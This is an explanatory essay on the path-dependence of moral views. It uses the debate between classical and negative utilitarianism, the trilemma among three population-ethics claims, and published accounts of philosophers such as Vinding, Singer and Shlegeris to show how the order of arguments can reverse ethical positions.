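# Path-dependence of moral views: how arguments reverse ethical positions, and what this means for defining stable values

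## What path-dependence of moral views means

A person's moral views are path-dependent when they depend on which arguments the person encountered, in what order, and when they stopped thinking about the question. The term comes from the social sciences. Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, traced it to the idea that a small early lead or a little bad luck could change the course of history.

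Suppose Ines accepts classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of happiness minus suffering, counting both equally. She therefore thinks that a huge and happy future population would be very good. Then she reads an argument that no amount of happiness can make up for one life of torture. She finds it convincing, drops the theory, and now opposes plans for the future that she would have backed a month before. Magnus Vinding describes a similar change in an essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering Focused Ethics* (2023). He recalls being a classical utilitarian who thought the absence of sentient life was tragic, and explains why he gave the view up.

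One reason to treat the later view as Ines's own is that she holds it after hearing more. But a third argument might return her to her first view, and if she had heard that argument earlier, the one that changed her mind might not have persuaded her. A value profile describes what a person values, and how much, at one time. Ines has two value profiles, a month apart, and anyone who wants to act on her values has to choose one.

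### Classical and negative utilitarianism

Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick were the classic defenders of utilitarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that an act is right if and only if the total good for all minus the total bad for all is greater than for any incompatible act. A classical utilitarian ranks outcomes by H − S, where H is total happiness and S is total suffering.

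Negative utilitarianism is a family of views on which reducing suffering is all that matters, takes priority over creating happiness, or matters much more than creating happiness. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord sorted these views into four forms and argued against all of them. He called two of them "lexical", meaning that no amount of a lower value can make up for a loss of a higher one, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match. The forms differ on whether it would be good to add a great many happy lives to the world if this also caused some suffering.

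| View | What counts | Price: one pinprick | Price: one life of torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Happiness and suffering equally | Good, with enough happiness | Good, with enough happiness |
| Weak negative | Both, but suffering more | Good, with somewhat more happiness | Good, with much more happiness |
| Lexical threshold | Both, but nothing offsets suffering past some point | Good, with enough happiness | Bad, if torture lies past that point |
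| Lexical | Both, but happiness only breaks ties | Bad | Bad |
| Absolute | Suffering only | Bad | Bad |

The lexical and absolute views give the same answers here. Ord distinguishes them by imagining a utopia that contains no suffering and is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes. A lexical negative utilitarian would prevent the loss, while an absolute one would be indifferent.

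Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, stated the threshold view exactly, in terms of whole lives. There is some level of lifetime welfare, L_tortured, so low that for any population X, and any group Y of people whose lives are all worth living,

X ≻ X + Y + [L_tortured],

where ≻ means "is morally better than" and the brackets stand for one person at that level. However large and happy Y is, the world is better without the whole package. Mogensen's definition ranks populations and stops there. A person could accept it and still deny that we must always bring about the best outcome.

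A number is more useful for describing the weak views. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, David Althaus introduced the N-ratio, which is how many times as much weight a person gives to reducing bads as to increasing goods. An N-ratio of 1 means equal weight. For a utilitarian, the value of an outcome becomes H − N × S, where H is happiness and S is suffering. No finite N reproduces the lexical or absolute views.

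A reversal is a change of moral view large enough to turn approval of an act or outcome into disapproval, or vice versa. Whether a shift is large enough depends on the act or outcome being judged. If a future holds fifty units of happiness for each unit of suffering, someone whose N-ratio rises from 1 to 40 still approves of it, but someone whose N-ratio rises from 40 to 60 comes to disapprove. A change of factual belief can look like a reversal. Althaus pairs the N-ratio with an E-ratio, the amount of good a person expects the future to hold for each unit of bad. If a person with an N-ratio of 40 lowers their E-ratio from 50 to 30, they stop welcoming the future they expect, even though their values haven't changed. Ord likewise points out that some people who concentrate on suffering are classical utilitarians who believe that most lives contain more suffering than happiness.

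The N-ratio also has a problem with units. Ord argued that "suffering matters more" is hard to make sense of because happiness and suffering have no obvious common scale. Knutsson (2016) countered that "both matter equally" needs a common scale just as much. Knutsson added that if judgements of amount already contain value judgements, two people can agree on the formula H − S and still disagree because one of them sees more suffering in the same patient. Althaus doubts that objective units exist and asks people about concrete trades instead, but a person's ratio can vary greatly between trades. His hypothetical Anna demands many years of flourishing for one minute of torture, yet would accept a week of depression for one good hour. Measured by duration, her ratio is above a million in the first trade and below one in a hundred in the second. A change in someone's N-ratio therefore means little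 unless both measurements used the same question.

### Why two profiles of one person can differ

Ines's answers might fluctuate randomly, without any argument, because of mood, tiredness or a different reading of the question. Althaus expects many people's N-ratios to vary over years or even weeks, and Rehren (2020) noted that stability over time was considered a signature feature of moral judgement, although researchers had done little to test this. If Ines's answers vary between 1 and 3 in an ordinary month, a move from 1 to 3 after reading an essay is no evidence that the essay had any effect.

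Her response to an argument is the difference between the profile she has after considering it and the one she would have had otherwise. The rule U_A takes any profile to the one she would hold after considering argument A. She responds to A if U_A(v) differs from v, where v is her profile.

Dependence on order takes at least two arguments. With U_B for the change that argument B makes, order matters for Ines if

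U_B(U_A(v)) ≠ U_A(U_B(v)).

The left side is her profile after hearing A and then B, and the right side is her profile after hearing B and then A. An invented example shows that two simple arguments are enough to make the order matter. Suppose A is an argument about torture that moves anyone who considers it halfway towards an N-ratio of 10, and B is an objection to unequal weights that moves them halfway towards 1. Ines starts at 1. If she hears A first, she moves to 5.5, and B then brings her down to 3.25. If she hears B first, she stays at 1 because she already weighs happiness and suffering equally, and A then moves her to 5.5. She would therefore accept a future with four units of happiness per unit of suffering if she heard A first, but refuse it if she heard B first.

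Many arguments would change her view without their order making a difference. If A multiplied her N-ratio by ten and B halved it, she would end up at 5 whichever came first.

Dependence on the starting view means that two people can hear the same arguments in the same order and still end up with different views because they started with different ones. Someone who starts at 20 and meets A and then B ends at 8, whereas Ines, who met them in the same order, ended at 3.25. Page also treats such cases separately. He uses "sensitivity to initial conditions" for deterministic systems, in which the starting point fixes everything after it. In early path dependence, by contrast, chance events along the way change the odds of what follows.

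Ines can't read the same essays for the first time twice, so an observer can't test her in both orders and compare the results. The observer has to compare groups that differ only in the order they happened to get, with enough people in each for the fluctuations to average out.

Wei Dai, in *Morality Isn't Logical*, gave a reason to suspect that order matters in ethics. In a consistent system of logic, a verified proof rules out any proof of the opposite. Moral reasoning has no comparable check, and people overturn one moral argument with another all the time. For all we know, Dai wrote, a person reasoning about fairness may be taking a random walk from conclusion to conclusion. This is a conjecture, and it leaves open how large the effect is in actual people.

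### Why a reversal alone does not show path-dependence

If Ines's reversal is more than fluctuation, it shows that she responded to an argument, but not that her path determines where her views end up. Page distinguishes outcome dependence, where the next outcome depends on history, from equilibrium dependence, where the long-run pattern depends on history. A process can have outcome dependence without equilibrium dependence.

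The invented example is a process of that kind. If Ines remembers both arguments and returns to them in turn, she moves from 1 to 5.5, 3.25, 6.6 and 3.8, and soon swings between 7 (just after A) and 4 (just after B). The same happens if she starts at 100 or reads B first. If each rereading moved her less than the last, as in a running average, she would settle at 5.5 regardless of where she started or which argument she read first, though she might reverse several times on the same question before then.

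Page illustrates the two possibilities with an urn that holds one maroon ball and one brown. If you repeatedly draw a ball, put it back and add one of the opposite colour, the mix tends towards half and half whatever the early draws were. If you add one of the same colour instead, the mix can settle at any proportion, such as 80 or 63 percent maroon. A reader who follows every persuasive essay with the best reply to it is something like the first case. A reader who follows each essay with more by the same author is closer to the second, and the early essays may permanently affect that reader's views.

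A theorem also gives conditions under which history must stop mattering in the long run. If a process has finitely many states, moves between them by fixed rules, and can eventually get from any state to any other, it has a single long-run distribution over outcomes. Lasting path-dependence in moral views therefore requires that the ways people respond to arguments change, that there be too many possible views for the theorem to apply, or that a person who adopts certain views be unable to return to earlier ones. People have converted in both directions between classical and negative utilitarianism, which is some evidence that neither view is impossible to leave, but only weak evidence, because the converts are mostly different people and one person may be unable to leave a view that another can. A single long-run distribution also need not mean a single view. Over an endless life, someone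 could switch back and forth between the two, spending a third of the time as a classical utilitarian and the rest as a negative one, without history mattering in the long run.

### Arguments never met, and stopping at different times

Ines may never come across B. Her profile is then U_A(v) instead of U_B(U_A(v)), and the two differ whenever B would have changed her views, even if the order of A and B makes no difference. Page calls a process "phat-dependent" (an anagram of "path") if it depends on which events have occurred but not on their order. In his example, jurors announce their opinions one by one. Jurors who only count the earlier votes for guilt and innocence are phat-dependent, while those who also consider the order of those votes are path-dependent.

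For moral views it makes sense to use "path-dependence" for both cases, because finding out what Ines values poses the same problem whether she missed an argument or met it late. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* uses the term more narrowly, only for processes in which early conditions continue to matter. It classes a process as merely outcome-dependent if recent history matters.

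In that strict sense, the Ines whose view keeps swinging is not path-dependent. But a researcher who interviews her just after A will record 7, and one who interviews her just after B will record 4. The view a person ends up with therefore also depends on when they stop reflecting, and people stop for reasons that have little to do with the merits, such as a thesis deadline or boredom. Long-run convergence is not much help if it takes longer than a lifetime. Page makes a similar point about systems with very many states, where equilibrium can take so long to arrive that predicting it becomes meaningless.

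### Whether a change of view can be a discovery

It would be easier to say which view is Ines's own if we knew she had discovered something. Whether there was anything for her to discover depends partly on what moral claims are. In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, Richard Ngo guesses that the core disagreement is over whether they are more like facts or more like preferences and tastes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as those who hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. If they are right, Ines's reversal could be either a discovery or a mistake. Path-dependence would not refute realism. A commenter on Dai's post compared present-day moralists to the Pythagoreans, who probably reached different answers about numbers depending on their state of mind, but whose confusion did not make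 arithmetic itself confused. Path-dependence would, however, give realists less reason to be confident that they have the facts right, since two people who end with contradictory views cannot both be correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes three main kinds of anti-realism. The first holds that moral judgements do not aim at truth, the second that they aim at it but always fail, and the third that moral facts exist but depend on us. For example, a diamond's price depends on what people think it is worth, but its being carbon does not. People can still be wrong about a price, and they can also be wrong about what they care about. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018), one reader gave the example of someone who values food above weight, gets fat and ill, and then decides their priorities should change.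 The reader called this a perfectly reasonable response to experience.

Armstrong's underdefined values are a harder case. Values are underdefined where the facts about a person do not settle a single answer. For example, when people have no strong opinion on a matter, their answer can vary with how the question is phrased. If nothing about Ines settles how much happiness would offset a life of torture, and no moral fact independent of her does either, then A-then-B and B-then-A lead her to different answers, and neither is a mistake. Ngo doubts that a person has a single "idealised version" to consult, so asking what Ines would think after ideal reflection might not help.

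## How arguments lead from classical to negative utilitarianism and back

In the invented example, each argument moved Ines according to a fixed rule. Real arguments usually show people that their existing beliefs conflict, so that they have to give up at least one. Three beliefs are enough to produce both the move from classical to negative utilitarianism and the move back.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

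- **P:** Each added happy life improves the world by the same amount.
- **Q:** No number of happy lives makes up for one life of torture.
- **R:** The value of a world is a single sum of finite amounts, one for each life in it.

Suppose all three are true. By P, every happy life adds some fixed positive amount h. By R, a life of torture subtracts a finite amount t. Adding n happy lives and one life of torture therefore changes the value of the world by nh − t, which is positive whenever n is greater than t/h. If a happy life adds 1 and a life of torture subtracts a million, a million and one happy lives are enough to outweigh the torture, which contradicts Q. Making the torture worse raises the number of happy lives needed, but that number is always finite.

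Ines has to give up at least one of the claims. If she gives up Q, she can remain a classical utilitarian and accept that enough happy lives can outweigh torture. She could also give suffering extra weight, so that more happy lives would be needed, but some number would still be enough.

If she gives up R, she can adopt a lexical view, with separate totals for torture and for everything else, and compare two worlds on the second total only when they tie on the first. Each happy life still adds the same amount to the second total, but no amount there can outweigh a life of torture. The philosopher Clark Wolf also denies that there is a single sum. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, he thinks pleasure has positive value but cannot cancel out pain.

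The simplest way to give up P is to say that happy lives add no value, which leads to absolute negative utilitarianism. But P is also false if each happy life adds less value than the one before, so that the total stays below a ceiling. Knutsson (2016) gives the example of a ceiling of one million units on the value of all happiness. Happiness could then make up for suffering that is as bad as 500,000 units of happiness are good, but never for suffering four times as bad. For instance, the first happy life might add 500,000 units and each later one half as much as the one before, so that the total approaches a million without reaching it.

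| Claim given up | Resulting view | Value of adding n happy lives and one life of torture |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Classical | nh − t, positive for large n |
| R | Lexical | Negative, because torture is compared first |
| P, happy lives add nothing | Absolute negative | −t |
| P, happiness has a ceiling | Capped | Always negative, if t exceeds the ceiling |

The cap has its own problems. It makes the value of a new happy life depend on how many others there are, including people long dead. Mogensen notes that critics usually hold such dependence against a theory, and recalls Derek Parfit's remark that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. A cap also makes small harms impossible to offset in a world that is already very happy. If happiness is half a unit below the cap, no further happiness can make up for a new pinprick that is bad by one unit.

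### How a change of weight flips a verdict

Ines can also reverse her view while keeping P and R, by changing her N-ratio. A world with 1,000 units of happiness (H) and 100 of suffering (S), scored as H − N × S, gets +900 at an N-ratio of 1, 0 at 10, and −9,000 at 100. The score changes sign when N equals the world's ratio of happiness to suffering, here 10, so moving from 9 to 11 is enough to reverse her verdict.

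Ines's ranking of two worlds can flip even if she approves of both. Suppose the alternative is a smaller world with 200 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. At an N-ratio of 8, the larger world scores higher, 200 to 120, but at 9 the smaller one does, 110 to 100. If Ines is choosing between plans for the future, that increase is enough to change which plan she supports.

In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus proposes measuring such weights by asking people to imagine a utopia of X people that also contains 100 people in extreme suffering, and to give the smallest X for which they would create it. Someone who answers 100,000 requires a thousand happy lives for each life of extreme suffering. Someone who answers "infinite" has in effect endorsed Q. Althaus also expects that people with very high ratios would shift their priorities only if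 those ratios changed dramatically. Reversals by weight alone should therefore be most common among people who are already close to a tipping point.

### Arguments for the negative view

Many arguments for the negative view support Q directly, by describing a trade that most people would refuse. In an example from Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), a broadcaster televises the torture of one person for the enjoyment of billions. On the classical view, the torture is a duty if the audience enjoys it enough. Our repulsion might come from the sadism or the use of a person as entertainment, so Vinding tries to hold these features constant in a second example. Pressing a button makes A torture B, which either gives C great pleasure or spares C even worse torture. C knows nothing about A or B in either case. Vinding thinks that pressing the button could be permissible only when it spares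 C the worse torture, however much pleasure C would get in the other case.

Vinding also appeals to Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. A few citizens leave when they learn of it, and many readers sympathize with them. Mogensen doubts that this sympathy comes from a belief in Q. Leaving does nothing for the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong than as an attempt to improve the world. He also imagines a version in which the child is in a far-off country and her misery no longer sustains the city, although rescuing her would still destroy its happiness. He does not have the same reaction to this version. Jamie Mayerfeld, considering a similar story by William James, reports that he still has his intuition after such a change.

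Mogensen's explanation weakens Omelas as evidence for Q. It weakens the button case less, because pressing the button uses B as a means in both versions. But nobody can picture "however much pleasure", so it is hard to tell whether we think no amount would be enough in the button case or only that an ordinary amount wouldn't be.

Trades within a single life give weaker support. Vinding guesses that the people most willing to suffer for happiness might accept one day of the worst suffering in exchange for ten years of the greatest bliss. That ratio of 3,650 days to one is far from equal weight when measured by duration. But anyone who takes the trade accepts that enough bliss can outweigh a day of the worst suffering, so the example supports a high N-ratio rather than Q. A classical utilitarian could also take the trade by holding that a day of the worst agony contains far more suffering than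 a day of bliss contains happiness.

Q also follows from premises that don't involve weighing torture against pleasure. Mogensen's first premise is that adding any number of happy lives to a world makes it worse if we also add enough slightly bad lives, which fall just short of being worth living. He then supposes that one life of torture is worse than any number of these slightly bad lives. So however many happy lives we add, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them, and one life of torture would outweigh them too because it is worse than all those slightly bad lives.

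Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, but he shows that rejecting it has unwelcome implications. If Ines rejects the claim about cancelling, she has to accept that some lives are so good that adding them can justify any number of slightly bad ones. If she rejects the claim about torture, then given his other assumptions she has to accept the "reverse repugnant conclusion" that ten billion lives of unbroken agony would be better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. A convinced classical utilitarian already accepts this conclusion, because R implies that enough small losses exceed any finite loss. Mogensen's argument can therefore persuade Ines only if she is less sure of R than of his premises.

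A different argument concerns P. Epicurus and Schopenhauer held that happiness is freedom from pain or want, and Lukas Gloor has defended a related view called tranquilism, on which an experience is bad only if it contains a craving for change. On such views, seeing a friend ends a longing, so what felt like a rise from neutral to good was a rise from slightly bad to neutral. A life full of pleasure would be at best free of problems, and creating it would add no value to the world. Vinding also describes a weaker version that keeps P but gives up R. It holds that happiness has some positive value, but so little that any reduction in suffering matters more.

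The evidence for the relief theory is thin. Vinding cites a review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who found that people have many more techniques for escaping bad moods than for inducing good ones. But people could put more effort into escaping bad moods even if some moods were better than neutral. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, reports that he cannot detect ever having had an experience above neutral, and that his main feeling at moments of great accomplishment has been relief. Other people say they have had such experiences, and Knutsson does not rely on their being wrong. He thinks the disagreement is over what to call an experience, and is unsure what more to say. If Ines is confident that she has felt better than neutral, the argument gives her little reason to drop P.

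Population size gives another reason to leave the classical view. Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. This follows from the classical view because it adds up welfare across people. Ten billion lives worth 100 units each total a trillion units, so more than a trillion lives worth one unit each would be better. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, Vinding adds the "very repugnant conclusion", which is that adding lives full of extreme suffering can improve the world if enough tiny pleasures come with them.

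Ines could escape both conclusions by no longer counting new happiness. But if she still adds up suffering, she must accept the reverse repugnant conclusion that enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony, because they contain more total suffering. A lexical threshold view can avoid both this and the very repugnant conclusion, but not the original repugnant conclusion, because nobody in Parfit's example is in agony. Someone who finds all three conclusions unacceptable has a reason to leave classical utilitarianism but will not be satisfied with either replacement.

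### Arguments for going back

The best-known argument against the negative view is in R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a short reply to Karl Popper's proposal that we should aim at the least avoidable suffering for all. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought we would all call this wicked, and that an ordinary utilitarian can explain why by pointing to the happiness in the lives destroyed. He added that, on the negative view, painless murder would benefit the victim. Even a somewhat painful murder might, since the suffering from a lifetime's toothache and illness usually outweighs "the brief misery of the stiletto".

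Smart argued against the absolute view, but his argument also counts against Q. If no number of happy lives makes up for one life of torture, and the future will almost certainly contain such a life, then it would be better if there were no future people. This follows whether Ines reached Q by giving up R or by capping the value of happiness. Mogensen mentions two ways to soften the result. Ines could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life that bad, though then the real cases of torture that persuaded her of Q may not count. Or she could treat Q as a ranking of outcomes and have other reasons for preserving humanity.

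Ord endorses Smart's argument and adds an objection to each form of the view. Against the absolute form, he uses the example of the utopia reduced to muzak and potatoes. Vinding, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, replies that the example relies on our dislike of losing what we already have. He says we should instead imagine choosing whether to create a blissful world or one whose inhabitants suffer nothing and miss nothing. Choosing the second then looks less mad, although someone who accepts P will still think it the worse choice.

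The lexical form avoids that objection. But suppose someone in the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and thinks the scent of the rose was well worth the pain. Ord argues that a lexical negative utilitarian would have to sacrifice nearly all the joy in that world to prevent the prick.

A threshold view avoids this, but Ord argues against it by imagining a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the one below it, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. If there were a thousand steps and each pain were ten per cent worse than the one below it, agony would be about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ times as bad. If one happy year makes up for a pinprick, that many happy years make up for the agony, provided that later years are worth as much as earlier ones. This is the conflict between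 P, Q and R again. Ord uses R to compare the pains and P to add up the years, and concludes that Q is false.

Knutsson objects that a lexical view need not make any pain "infinitely worse" than another. Its defenders can say only that some suffering is worse than any number of milder pains, and that the boundary is vague, like the one between bald and not bald. Vinding also objects that Ord assumes values are real numbers that add up, which rules out lexical views from the start. Both replies are fair, but the argument also works without infinities or real numbers. Suppose that, for every pain in the series, a slightly milder pain in enough people would be worse than that pain in one person. If these comparisons can be chained together, enough pinpricks are worse than one person's agony. Anyone who denies that conclusion must reject a step, even if vagueness means that nobody can say which.

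Risk makes the threshold harder to defend. In the discussion of *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, one participant asks whether we would prefer ten years of annoying pain to a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. If avoiding excruciating pain has strict priority and every chance of it counts, we should choose the ten years. Defenders of the threshold could ignore very small chances, but then they need a cut-off for probability as well as for pain.

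That leaves the weak view, on which suffering counts more than happiness, but only by a finite factor. Ord supposes that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each contributes to a person's wellbeing, so everyone would be better off by 5 units. But if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness (an N-ratio of 10), the trade scores 10 − 50 = −40, and a weak negative utilitarian would have to oppose it even though it is good for every person it affects.

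Knutsson answers that suffering may also count for more in a person's own wellbeing, in which case the trade is bad for the people who want it. This removes the conflict between morality and self-interest. However, if suffering gets the same extra weight in both, then morality counts suffering and happiness equally once they are measured by their contribution to wellbeing. The view would then differ from Ord's mainly in how much harm it attributes to suffering. Knutsson also doubts that everyday life offers clear examples of such trades, since exercise and hard work prevent later suffering. His clearest example is someone who accepts a day of illness in a medical trial to buy champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine, and he finds it reasonable to call that imprudent.

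### Whether world destruction counts against both theories

Knutsson replies to Smart that similar arguments are at least as damaging to classical utilitarianism. Suppose someone can painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings who have a slightly greater sum of happiness minus suffering. If no better option is available, a classical utilitarian has to approve. Knutsson applies this even to a paradise without suffering, where the killer's only reason would be that the replacements are happier.

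In some cases only the classical utilitarian is committed to the killing. If the present world has 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and the replacement would have 2,000 and 1,000, the classical score rises from 900 to 1,000. An absolute negative utilitarian would prefer to leave everyone alive, because the replacement contains ten times as much suffering. With Smart's weapon and no replacement, only the negative utilitarian is committed to the killing. Critics therefore can't say that the negative view permits mass killing in every case where the classical view does, and in others as well.

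Knutsson goes further and finds the classical implications more objectionable. He points out that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill others. But Smart's ruler kills people who threaten nobody, many of whom want to go on living, so the comparison does not clearly favour negative utilitarianism. Knutsson also argues that little would be lost because most sentient beings fare terribly. He cites two experts who rated the lives of caged laying hens at −8 and −7 on a scale from −10 to 10, though they gave beef cattle 6 and 2. If he is right about the overall balance, classical utilitarians also have reason to think the present world is bad, so his argument gives no reason to prefer negative utilitarianism.

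Knutsson is more persuasive about what the theories recommend in practice. Classical and negative utilitarians both have reason to cooperate with people who want to live. Killing all humans could leave more wild animals to suffer, and sentient life could evolve again even if someone killed every sentient being. An attempt to replace humanity could also fail and prevent a great deal of happiness. Knutsson thinks the two theories are about equally likely to recommend killing everyone in a real situation, but he does not claim to have settled this.

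Knutsson's comparison is deliberately about killing, and the result changes if nobody kills anyone. If a natural event painlessly ended all life in a world with 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, a classical utilitarian would count a loss of 900, and an absolute negative utilitarian would count a gain of 100. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, has written warmly about humanity peacefully giving way to happier successors, and people who would condemn the killing could well agree with him. They would probably be harder to persuade that the empty world is an improvement. Knutsson therefore has a good answer to someone who rejects negative utilitarianism because it could require mass killing and then adopts the classical view, but he has not answered someone who objects that the lost happiness was worth having.

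### Accepting the logic and rejecting a premise

Neither Vinding nor Ord needs to find a mistake in the other's reasoning. Both can accept that P, Q and R cannot all be true, and Vinding can conclude that P or R is false while Ord concludes that Q is. Ord notes that we feel much the same about the suffering of a million people as about that of a billion, so our sense that no amount of happiness could be enough may reflect a failure to grasp large numbers. Vinding, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, replies that we have no better reason to trust the intuition that many small goods must together outweigh a great evil.

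Since at least one of P, Q and R is false, Ines's probabilities for them can add up to no more than 2. If she starts at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, she has to lower the total by at least 0.4, but the proof does not determine which probabilities to lower. Suppose that after reading Vinding she settles on 0.8 for P, 0.65 for Q and 0.55 for R. R is now the least credible, so she adopts a lexical view. Then she reads Smart, lowers Q to 0.5 and raises R to 0.7. Now Q is the least credible, so she returns to classical utilitarianism without changing her mind about whether the proof is valid.

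## People who reversed their ethical view and the reasons they give

Ines is invented, but several people have published accounts of how their ethical views changed. Some dropped a premise, as she did. Others also mention causes that aren't arguments about ethics, such as which thinkers they trusted or how hard a theory was to live by.

### A premise that came to look false

Magnus Vinding no longer believes that each added happy life improves the world. In *Why I Used to Consider the Absence of Sentience Tragic*, he traces his former classical utilitarianism mostly to a wish to be consistent. He believed that death is bad, and he reasoned that death leaves the world with less sentient life than it would otherwise have had, as does failing to create a happy person. He concluded that failing to create a happy person is just as bad as the end of a happy life, and that leaving a huge happy population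 uncreated would in some ways be equivalent to genocide. This struck him as counterintuitive, but he didn't think immediate intuitions should settle moral questions. The only other way he saw to be consistent was to stop thinking of death as bad, which seemed even less plausible.

He now compares this reasoning to a maths riddle with a hidden error. He thinks death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, not because sentience stops, since sentience also stops every night when we fall asleep and we rarely mind. Nobody suffers or leaves a project unfinished by not being created, so he can believe that death is bad without believing that it is bad not to create someone.

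The comparison with sleep is weak because people expect to wake up. But Vinding is right that his old argument also needed the premise that death is bad because it reduces the amount of sentience. Dropping that premise removes one of his reasons to believe P, but it gives him no reason to think P is false or to give suffering more weight than happiness. Someone else could reject the premise but hold that death is bad because it deprives a particular person of future happiness. On that view too, not creating someone deprives nobody, but happiness can matter as much as before. The essay therefore explains why Vinding lost confidence in the classical view better than it explains why he came to put suffering first.

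In the 1970s Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, proposed a way of valuing populations that avoided the repugnant conclusion. Derek Parfit attacked the proposal in the book where it appeared. In *Twenty Questions*, Singer calls this the most devastating criticism he ever received. He dropped the proposal and has been unsure what to believe about population ever since, though he leans towards adding up everyone's welfare and accepting the repugnant conclusion.

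### Changes that began outside ethics

Singer's better-known change was from preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy the preferences of everyone affected as far as possible, to hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter. While he still held the preference view, he told The Sun Magazine that the traditional concern with pleasure and pain was "a little too narrow".

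Peter Singer told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2019), in *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, that he had first changed his mind about what moral judgements are. For many years he had largely followed R. M. Hare, who held that a moral judgement is a prescription, like a command, which the speaker must be willing to apply to everyone. This requires the speaker to imagine being in each person's position, with that person's preferences, and Singer thought preference utilitarianism followed from it. But he came to see that people could simply decline to use words such as "ought", and that nothing in Hare's theory made this irrational. Partly under Parfit's influence, he accepted that some things are objectively good whether or not anyone prefers them, which allowed him to ask whether satisfying a crazy preference is really good.

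Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, says he began to doubt the preference view around 2011. He became convinced of the hedonistic view in discussions with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek while they were writing a book together. In *Twenty Questions*, Singer says that the "final push" came from her criticism of preference utilitarianism and her response to Robert Nozick's experience machine. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and many philosophers take our reluctance to plug in as a sign that we value things other than experiences.

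The order of these events may have mattered. If de Lazari-Radek had made her criticism while Singer still accepted Hare's theory, he might have dismissed it, because he thought that theory gave him a reason to count preferences. But he might then have remembered it and accepted it once he had dropped the theory. In that case the order would have affected when he changed his mind, but not the view he ended up with.

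Few of Singer's practical verdicts needed to change. He told The Sun Magazine that the two theories largely agree because most sentient beings strongly prefer to enjoy their lives and avoid pain. One difference concerns killing. Singer says that on the hedonistic view, it no longer matters directly whether a victim is aware of existing over time, but it can still matter indirectly because beings who know that others like them are being killed will fear for themselves.

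Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, used to be a hedonic utilitarian who would have advocated pressing a button that turned all of humanity into a uniform substance optimized for happiness. He now thinks people shouldn't press such buttons, and he considers death bad and beauty good in themselves.

Part of Shlegeris's explanation concerns consciousness. He spent about a hundred hours on a philosophy of mind project with the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, and came to think of consciousness as a fuzzy category, like life. Dogs and trees are clearly alive, but there is no sharp answer for viruses. Hedonic utilitarianism had appealed to him partly because it seemed simple, but it loses much of that simplicity if deciding what counts as pleasure or suffering takes many arbitrary judgement calls.

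He also changed how he uses theories. He used to act on the one that best combined simplicity with fit to his intuitions, but now he mixes all the theories that resonate with him. This kind of change can reverse a verdict even if every theory seems as plausible as before. Suppose someone has 40 per cent confidence in a theory that favours pressing the button and 30 per cent in each of two theories that oppose it. They press the button if they act on the most plausible theory, but refuse, by 60 to 40, if they weight each theory by their confidence in it.

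### Trust, cooperation and the strain of living by a theory

Shlegeris says his early enthusiasm came partly from liking and trusting hedonic utilitarians. He admired people like Brian Tomasik, an essayist who drew attention to the suffering of wild animals and insects, and whose views he saw as close to hedonic utilitarianism. He was suspicious of people with more complex values because they seemed too terrified of dying to judge whether the future would be better without humanity. His suspicion eased after several of them told him they would happily die to stop other people dying.

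If Shlegeris had been discounting their arguments because he suspected a selfish motive, their willingness to die gave him good reason to reconsider them, though it is not evidence that death is bad in itself. Someone who met the same people in a different order, or never met one of the groups, might well have trusted different arguments.

Shlegeris also gives cooperation as a reason. He now sees himself more as part of a community whose members should look for trades that benefit everyone, and he puts more value on rules such as not killing people without their consent. He also mentions the unilateralist's curse. If many people could each take a drastic step alone, the person who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it.

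A member of a utilitarian forum using the name Hedonic Treader gave a similar concern as one reason for no longer supporting utilitarianism. In *Negative-leaning utilitarianism as classical utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2013) had told the forum that he would reserve the right to override a person's calm and informed choice to suffer in exchange for pleasure. Hedonic Treader replied that openly attacking people's autonomy erodes trust, but still believed that trade-offs between pleasure and pain are objectively real. A utilitarian could accept the point about trust as practical advice, and Tomasik conceded that in real life it may often be better to let people choose. So we can't tell from someone's refusal to press Shlegeris's button whether they have changed their mind about what is valuable or only about how to treat people who disagree.

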